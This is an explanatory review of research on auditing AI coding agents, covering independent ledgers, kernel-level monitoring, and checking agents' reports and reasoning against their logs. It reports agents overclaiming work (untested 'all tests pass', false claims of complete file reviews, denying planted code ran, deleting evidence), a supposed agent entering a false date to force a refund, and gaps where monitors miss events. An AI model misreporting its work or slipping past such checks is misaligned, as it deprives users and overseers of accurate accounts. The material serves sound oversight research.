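Gemini has the highest detection rate, but that rate alone doesn't show how useful its flags are, since flagging every record would score 100%. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, of which 50 are altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag about 43 of the altered records and 396 of the clean ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Claude would flag about 24 altered records and 49 clean ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the altered records.

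Gemini's results on small changes seem to reflect mostly a tendency to answer "altered". For the smallest quarter of the changes, it flagged 97% of the altered copies but also 83% of the clean originals. Some of its false alarms occurred because the researchers had replaced repeated text with placeholders, which they estimate added about ten percentage points to its false-alarm rate.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones.

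Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented claim about passing tests, because those records contained no output from such a test run. But when the researchers asked it only what happened in the run, it quoted the claim every time and attributed it to the agent. The samples are small, but they suggest that it helps to ask a model directly whether anything in the record lacks support.

### Building a second account

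A coding harness has to call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded what happened at both points, in a ledger outside the harness.

1. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model, saves every request and reply.
2. A separate process logs each program that starts, the exit code it returns when it ends, and each change to a file.
3. These entries go into a database that only accepts additions. A hash chain links the rows, and a public timestamping service signs the latest hash.
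4. Another small program copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, so that later edits to the record are visible.
5. After the run, a script splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of agent text, one tool call's arguments or one tool result.
6. The script looks in the record for each unit from the ledger. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
7. The script then looks in the ledger for each unit from the record. If one is missing, the harness invented or changed it.

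Suppose the payment service rejects the refund for order 17. The harness passes the error to the model but writes "accepted" in entry 5. The proxy has a copy of the request that contained the error. Step 6 detects that the error is missing from the record, and step 7 detects that the recorded "accepted" was never sent to the model.

Harnesses also write some text of their own, which would cause false alarms in step 7, so the researchers exempt certain entries based on their place in the record's structure. Splitting records into units takes 15 to 26 lines of code for each format, and the rest of the system takes about 230 lines. The proxy adds about a millisecond to a model call. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' version takes up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system saves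 each version.

### How well the comparison worked

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged in step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| aider modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
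| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, cline and opencode, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs are closer to a real audit than the two tests above them, because the researchers had written no unit-splitting rules on those records and the script read one record at a time. But nearly a third of the clean records set off a false alarm under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these alarms occurred because a run's last tool result often doesn't go back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers had exempted this case for cline and extended the exemption to two other harnesses after reading the records. The extension makes sense, but it means the figure of 1 in 115 does not come from a fair test.

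To deal with this problem, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The script then reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records, the strongest result in the study. Rules that were too loose could also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and the script flagged all 199.

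Zero false alarms in 84 clean records is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. That count covers only step 7. Step 6 flagged missing content in 15 of the 84 clean records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, and the content really was missing. In the later cline runs, step 6 flagged 6 of 28 clean records because cline shortens long file contents before saving them. An auditor would have to investigate such cases to rule out concealment.

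The figure of 52 of 56 for cline and opencode is also a little less certain. The researchers' preregistered scoring script could not read opencode's database export properly and counted only three of eight omissions. They later decoded the export and counted all eight. With the script's original count, the total would be 47 of 56.

In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found one kind of fabrication that went undetected. A small fix then blocked it.

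These results support using a second account, but they do not show that a script is better than a reader with the same material. When the researchers asked readers about the fault, giving them the ledger hardly changed their accuracy on the Claude runs. They never asked readers to use the ledger to look for alterations.

### When both accounts agree on something false

Agreement between the record and the proxy's log shows that the harness saved the messages correctly, but not that the messages are true. If a model falsely claims to have run the tests, both will contain the claim.

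A harness could also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent to replace a failing test's output with a passing result before it reached either the model or the record. The proxy then logged the false result too. The replacement occurred in 11 of 14 runs, and in all 11 the test program's exit code showed the failure. None of 14 unmodified runs set off an alarm. In two of the modified runs, the agent left the fault unfixed. Claude judged both correctly from the record alone but called both fixed when it also had the ledger, so more evidence can make a reader's answer worse.

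The last tool result remains a weak point. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the script missed two alterations, one of which changed "failed" to "passed" in a final test output. The proxy had no copy of that output, and the other log had only an exit code. This matters because the last test of a run is often the one an auditor most wants to see.

The script also does not check prompts, so it would not detect it if the harness misreported what the employee asked for in entry 1 of order 17. The proxy can save only what the provider sends, so it cannot recover reasoning that the provider withholds.

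### Observation from the operating system

Exit codes give only a rough account of what happened on a computer. A coding agent can write a script and run it with one tool call, and that script can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet. The action log may contain only the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that observes runs from outside the agent's process, partly to capture actions of helper scripts that the agent's own log may omit.

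Several such systems work in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must use requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel once the kernel has verified that they are safe. AgentSight intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and monitors its system calls, so an investigator can compare the model's instructions with what the computer did. Dai and colleagues call it the closest earlier system to their own. They add the two-way comparison with the harness's record and measure how well that comparison works.

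Ordinary logs can miss very short processes because a program may start and finish between a monitor's periodic checks. The process that launched it may also exit, which breaks the link back to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026) addresses these problems by tracking processes and files from the kernel.

A command can also change between the harness and the program that runs it. Many harnesses wrap the model's command in another command, and a shell such as PowerShell may then interpret it differently. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that a log contains what the agent sent and the result, but not what the system received. Its method replaces the program that would run the command with one that only reports what it receives. This can reveal a mismatch even when the harness has accurately saved everything it had.

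Every recorder can miss events. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for signed session logs, describes a recorder that can attach to events from the harness or read the harness's transcript, and warns that each method captures only the calls that reach it. Kernel logs have the opposite weakness to action logs, since they contain a lot about files and processes but little about the task. Researchers have rarely compared the two on the same runs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) makes that comparison its central question and reports that none of the earlier tool-call monitors it reviews had paired their data with a kernel trace.

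### If the auditor doesn't trust the operator

The independent ledger in *Hearsay* protects against a dishonest harness. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route except the proxy and prevented the harness from writing to the proxy's part of the ledger. But *Hearsay* assumes that the operator, who runs the sandbox, is honest. The operator owns the database and can remove its protections.

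The study's most important limit for an outsider is probably that the shop runs the ledger itself. An auditor who suspects the shop has no more reason to trust its ledger than its other documents. The public timestamps do not solve this, since they protect only against later changes.

The model provider may hold its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the proxy's log byte for byte, and the script produced the same findings from either source on all 84 runs. In later tests, the provider returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Those copies also matched, but the remaining calls could not be checked against an outside record. Cline and opencode stream their requests, unlike the other three harnesses.

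Provider copies also expire. The researchers retrieved theirs within 24 hours. According to Darinor's blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, and customers with zero-retention terms have no copy at all. An auditor who arrives after six months would then be too late, unless somebody had already requested the copies. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no outside provider to ask. Even a complete set of copies covers only the exchange with the model, so it cannot establish what happened on the computer.

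Another option is to send evidence to an outside party during the run. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, who plans to offer a hosted service that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Like any outside anchor, this would expose later deletions but not SWE-agent's missing calls, because SWE-agent never wrote entries for them. *Airlock* (2026) goes further by using a recorder outside the agent to log its network and file operations, and anchoring those records in a remote tamper-proof log.

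### Actions on someone else's computer

The study's tasks were all in code repositories, where files and processes reveal most of what an agent does. A refund, however, happens on the payment service's computers, so a log of the shop's own processes might show that the harness connected to the service, but not whether the service sent €40. The auditor would need to use the service's list of refunds as the ledger.

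Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply the same idea to companies' claims about their agents. To support the claim that an agent logs every external action, they require the log to be compared in both directions with an independent record in which every such action must appear. They check completeness separately from integrity because a log cannot reveal events that were never recorded in it.

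In their invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email. The rule behind the claim covers emails with attachments and requires a person to approve a permission for each one beforehand. The agent's log records that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window, and the mail gateway's log records that it went out. The authorisation server, which issues the permissions, has none on file for it. If the server's log is complete for that period, this email contradicts the claim. The example shows why it helps to have records from three different systems, since the agent's log alone would have suggested that the company followed its rule.

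One unapproved email is enough to contradict such a claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the gateway captured every relevant email, and a matching permission for each. If a necessary record is lost, Zhao and colleagues call the claim undecidable. They also accept that no comparison can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. If the refund agent had a second payment account that nobody told the auditor about, the shop's log and the first payment service's list could still match.

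## Do agents' final reports match their logs?

If a log is reasonably complete, a reader can use it to check the agent's final report. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that makes this possible for everyday programming. Developers install a tool that records their sessions with a coding agent, including prompts, messages and tool calls, and publishes the recordings alongside their code. Each session is one conversation, which may include several requests. The dataset now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories (shared folders of project code). Earlier releases were much smaller. The developers are early adopters who chose to be recorded, so the data may not resemble work on private company code.

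### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They compared the plan the agent stated, the tool calls it made, and its last message to the developer, which they treated as the final report. They used a language model to split the plans into steps and the reports into claims.

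Their first measure is *omission*, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The log for order 17 has two actions, the lookup and the refund. If the final report included only the refund, omission (the share of logged actions left out of the report) would be 0.5. Mean omission across 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so the average report included about one in eleven logged actions.

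The researchers also tested *recoverability*, which is how well the logged actions can be reconstructed from the report. A model read only the report and listed the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and executing. The researchers then compared this list with the real log using an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

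These numbers exaggerate the problem, because a summary has to leave out most actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below 0.93 on omission, even if every claim is true. The median score was 0.949. Recoverability has a similar limit. If the model lists four actions and the log has 59, the F1 score can be at most about 0.13. They accept that reports are inevitably shorter than logs. They also reject a formula of the same form for another measure because of this limit, but they keep it here.

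Both results therefore mostly reflect how short reports are. A developer who asked for a bug fix rarely needs a list of every file the agent opened. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an omission is a weak sign that something went wrong.

It matters more whether the claims are true. A human coder judged both of these claims unsupported:

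| Claim in the final report | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve steps that read files or ran commands. Every command searched the text of the test files, and none ran a test. |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits, and commands that display the state of the code. Nothing uploaded the changes. |

This kind of comparison relies on the log being complete. Claude Code produced 83% of these sessions, but Dai and colleagues' audit left it out. If Claude Code dropped a tool call from its log, a true claim could look false.

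Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common unsupported claims are. Simple rules settled 45.2% of the claims, for example by matching a file name in the report to one in the log. A model judged most of the rest. Together, the rules and the model classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported.

The model's verdicts then failed a check. The human coder judged 99 of the same claims without seeing those verdicts, and the two agreed on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, while the human labeled only 36% that way. The researchers report the 35.3% figure but rightly draw no conclusion from it. They also point out that the model's leniency would make the omission rate look lower than it is.

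### Reports that follow the plan

The study's other question was whether reports describe what the agent had planned instead of what it did. To compare the texts with the log, the researchers turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of the six action types. LCS(A, B) is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both A and B in the same order, though other steps may come in between. The *repair index* is then

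repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where |R| is the number of steps in the report. It is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log. *Divergence* measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, so the first term of the repair index is 1. Only the edit is in the log, so the second term is 0.5 and the repair index is 0.5. Divergence is 1/3 because one of the three planned steps never happened.

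In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to fit the log better. The repair index rose with divergence from the plan (rank correlation 0.548), and when agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

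That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the report, because it would be least accurate about the sequence of events when the agent had changed course. However, some of the correlation may come from the formulas, since divergence and repair are both calculated from the log. A log with few types of action will match the plan poorly, which raises divergence, and match the report poorly, which raises repair. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but this did not control for the variety of actions in the log. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the correlation remains when the report cannot have drifted towards that plan.

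The six types are also too coarse to distinguish editing the wrong file from editing the right one, so a report can match the log perfectly and still be false.

### What false claims look like

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and took one report from each, which left 435 reports after they removed unsuitable ones. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool calls, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that went beyond them, but not merely because there was no test.

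The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The study did not count claims as unfaithful if the records could neither confirm nor refute them, so the true share may be higher.

To classify false claims, the researchers used a separate set of cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

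| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder contained 10. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the work to the wrong repository. |
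| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it as the cause. |

Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. In the third example, the tests passed and the upload succeeded, so someone skimming the log would have found plenty of signs of success. An auditor has to check that the evidence exists and that it concerns the right repository, version or condition.

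The shares probably depend on what developers notice. Developers are more likely to complain about a feature that still doesn't work than about a wrong count, so overstated success could make up less than 69.3% of all false claims. The challenges led to a mean of 4.3 further developer turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues then used the categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the log up to that point, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

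The test used 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. The published error rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 and raised 78.

This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't show that the categories produced it. The baseline had only a vague request, and telling it to check every claim might have helped as much. The researchers also wrote both the categories and the labels, and they acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Some false alarms are debatable too. In one, FaithDetector rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent never looked at the file afterwards. The annotators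 had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only the problems that developers raised. It covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from another recording tool, SpecStory. A model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, typically by announcing success too early.

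That percentage is a share of complaints and amounts to about 3,600 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions had more than one. Annotators in the previous study found a false or unsupported claim in 37 of every 100 reports. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers don't complain about many such claims, either because they don't notice them or because they fix the problem without saying so.

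Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues infer from this that agents' coding is improving faster than their reporting, but the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. Episodes of every kind became less frequent per developer message, so a larger share need not mean more false reports. A shift toward terminal sessions could also explain part of the rise, since agents that run in a terminal misreported their work in 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. Within each group, the rise was not statistically significant.

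### Reviews that skip files

Researchers studying real sessions have to work out afterwards what an accurate report would have contained. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) establish this in advance with a test called OverclaimBench. The agent is asked to review between 100 and 519 files, write a short brief and say how it scoped its review. The five tasks are a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release some payment software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team.

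The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Proprietary models used their own companies' harnesses, and open-weight models used Claude Code. Each set of files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model.

To measure what an agent read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as *touched* if at least one of these distinctive lines appeared in a tool result that reached the agent or one of its subagents, the helper agents it can start. Naming a file is not enough. The definition is deliberately lenient because a single line suffices, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the distinctive lines. It is strict in one respect, because a search that finds nothing in a file does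 not count as touching it.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A Claude model then compared the final report and any saved brief with the list of touched files. A run counted as an *admission* if the agent disclosed the gap and as an *explicit overclaim* if it falsely claimed a complete review. In the remaining runs, the agent did neither. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading, and together these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

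| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap disclosed | Gap not disclosed | Complete review claimed | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
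| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40. Some readers may object that a summary must leave things out, so an agent has no duty to mention unread files. Because the columns are separate, they can ignore the fourth, and 409 runs with an explicitly false claim remain (52.8% of the incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs). The objection is also weaker here than for the omission measure, because the prompt asked about the scope of the review. An agent that doesn't mention that 40 files went unread has failed to answer the question, whereas nobody asks a coding agent to list all 59 of its actions.

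The choice of column also changes which models look worst. Grok-4.6 made an explicitly false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but failed to disclose the gap in 54. Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or denied it in every incomplete run.

### Delegation and missed defects

Subagents might help, since each can read part of the material. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 more runs on six Claude and GPT models. The agent had to use subagents in half of the runs and was not allowed to use them in the other half.

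| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude from the third row that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The last row, calculated from their figures, is more favourable to delegation. A user who required subagents would receive about a third fewer misleading reports. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions also aren't comparable, because delegation led to many more complete reviews, and those still incomplete may have been harder to report accurately. Still, the fact that several agents worked on a report is not a reason to trust it more.

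OverclaimBench also tests whether agents miss more defects when they leave files unread. Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, 42.0% in runs where they did not disclose that they had left files unread, and 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

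The agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, at 76.8%, so falsely claiming a complete review did not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim harms users because it gives them no reason to look again.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus and used large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates would probably be lower for a one-line code change.

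### When only an outside record exposes the false report

In OverclaimBench, the agent's tool results contradict its report, but tool results sometimes don't contain enough information to do that. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports with a record kept outside the agent's environment.

Python programs load ready-made modules by name. If Python searches the working folder first, a file there with the same name as a standard module can load in its place. An attacker can use this, called *module shadowing*, to run code without giving the agent any instructions. The researchers planted such a file in a folder and asked agents to do a simple data-processing task. The file passed on everything from the real module, so the task still worked, but it also wrote a marker file. A separate monitor recorded every change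 to the folder and the marker.

Fifteen models each made six attempts, three with a module that programs usually load directly and three with one that other modules usually load. The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 attempts. The final report mentioned the problem in only 13 of those 62. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. GLM-5.3 wrote the report for the run with 19.

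Those three denials were false, but the agents may not have known. An ordinary command to run a script can load the planted file through another module, and the action log may not mention it. Agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 runs, however, so in at least 33 runs they showed awareness and left it out of the report. The prompt did not ask about security, but most users would want to know that untrusted code had run on their computer.

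Inspecting the folder afterwards could also mislead an auditor. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 runs and overwrote it in four, so an auditor would need the monitor's history to establish what had happened. The trials used one harness and three attempts per model in each condition, so they are better evidence that such reports occur than of how often they do.

### Why the rates differ

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower percentage, based on complaints posted online. The study collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated work badly. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misrepresented its actions. This does not contradict the other studies, because each percentage has a different denominator.

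| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, module shadowing | Reports that deny the planted code ran | 62 runs in which it did | 4.8% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Misrepresented actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | 10.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues, work reports | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
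| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 1,140 runs | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 774 incomplete runs | 80.4% |

The rate of unfaithfulness can differ considerably depending on whether it is counted per claim or per report. In the FaithDetector test, about one claim in five was unfaithful, but 37.24% of the sampled reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. A longer report has more chances to be wrong, so an agent that writes long reports can do worse per report than one that writes short reports, even if its claims are just as accurate.

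How each study selected its cases also affects what it found. People post on Reddit about failures that are unusual or annoying, and Mittal and colleagues say their counts do not estimate how common each failure is. The 73 experienced users they surveyed had most often encountered different failures from the ones that dominated the posts. SWE-chat covers ordinary work by people who chose to have their sessions recorded, and OverclaimBench consists of tasks that tempt an agent to stop early.

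The studies also differ in how strictly they judge an agent's claims. OverclaimBench counts a file as read if the agent saw one line of it, and it checks only claims about which files the agent read. The annotators of work reports checked all kinds of claims and counted those that went beyond the evidence, even if they might have been true. A single rate of false reporting for agents would therefore mean very little without the task, the unit and the rule for counting a claim as false.

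### False reports and intent

None of these measures shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say this about the repair index, and OverclaimBench defines an overclaim without reference to intent. A report can be false because the model lost track of what it had done, inferred success from a partial check, or produced the kind of sentence that usually ends such a report.

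Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it did, it restated the flawed step in its correct form without noting the change, and falsely claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A possible innocent explanation is that the model recognised a familiar proof and reproduced that version instead of checking the one in the file.

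The same researchers suggest, but did not test, that training could encourage overclaiming. If a grader sees only the final answer, a model may score worse for admitting that it left files unread than for claiming that its report is complete, and it would then learn to claim completeness. Logs of real sessions also reveal little about causes. Tang and colleagues used a model to annotate the causes of inaccurate self-reports, and 48% of the causes it assigned were "cannot determine". Distinguishing a lie from a mistake would take evidence that the log lacks, such as the model's internal activity just before it wrote the claim.

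## How far does the recorded reasoning explain the actions?

Unlike a final report, stated reasoning comes before the action. It is part of the model's input when the model generates the tool call, so it can influence what the model does. This makes it the most promising evidence in a transcript about why an agent did something. But much of a model's computation never becomes text, and that computation can determine the action regardless of what the model writes.

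### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Faithfulness* is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects what produced the action. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can use the reasoning to predict or detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test. Faithfulness covers all the causes of an action, while monitorability concerns one property at a time, so the same reasoning can do badly on one and well on the other.

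Suppose the lamp in order 17 arrived 45 days ago, outside the 30-day limit, and the refund tool requires the agent to enter the delivery date. The model writes that the customer sounds upset and deserves a refund, and that the tool will accept the request if the date is 20 days ago. It then enters the false date. Later tests show that the customer's mood makes no difference, and that the model does this whenever the employee's job title contains the word "manager". The reasoning is unfaithful because it cites the customer's mood and omits the job title. Yet anyone who read it would have known that the agent was about to enter a false date.

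### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness changes something in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example by saying that a professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint. If not, count it as unfaithful.

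Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's stated reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which changed the model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to newer models that reason at length before answering, and found that these models also often left out hints they had used.

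Step 3 has a weakness, because a model can change its answer by chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by asking Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same 198 science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, the test would have counted those 16 as unfaithful reasoning.

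*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that the test confuses leaving something out with misrepresenting it. A readable account of a huge parallel computation has to omit most of it, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. When Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small open-weight models, they got the usual result, with at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful in every condition.

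To tell these apart, they sampled each hinted question 128 times. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, the average reached almost 0.9 for one model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It barely rose for hints in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

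If a model becomes more likely to mention the hint at least once as the number of attempts grows, Zaman and Srivastava treat this as a sign that its recorded reasoning is incomplete. But this would happen with any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An auditor usually has the log of only one run, so the 13% is the relevant number.

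Anthropic has since written in several system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that the test no longer works because recent models rarely use the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them on thirty models with six kinds of hint. All thirty models still followed hints, though newer Claude models followed them less often than older ones.

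The models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researcher removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. This may be because a model can often argue for a correct answer without relying on the hint.

Redwood's results also depend on which model judges the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus found considerably less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and there were no correct labels to show which judge was right. A percentage from this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint, the judge and whether the hinted answer was right.

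### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also test reasoning by altering it and letting the model continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the text short, paraphrased it or added mistakes. If the model's answer differs after such a change, the answer depended on the text.

For order 17, a researcher would take the transcript up to entry 4, change "9 days ago" to "45 days ago" in the reasoning alone, and have the model produce the tool call again. If the model declines to issue the refund, the sentence about the date affects the action. If it refunds the €40 anyway, the sentence may have had no influence, or the model may have followed the conflicting database result in entry 3 instead of the edited sentence. Outsiders can run this test only if they can edit the raw reasoning, which rules out the hosted models that return a summary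 or an encrypted block.

Zaman and Srivastava applied such a test to reasoning that had already failed the hint test, replacing the whole text with three dots. For one of the Llama models with the professor hint, this changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, so in those cases the text had influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. The other two models mostly stayed below 20% with that hint.

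They also made the models "unlearn" individual reasoning steps by adjusting their parameters, then checked whether the answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is generous because one such step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful.

Reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. A hint towards B might lead the model to write arguments for B, which might then lead it to choose B. Someone who reads only the text would correctly conclude that the arguments influenced the answer but would not know that the hint prompted them. Researchers can plant a hint to test whether the text mentions a particular cause, and they can alter the text to test whether it affects the answer.

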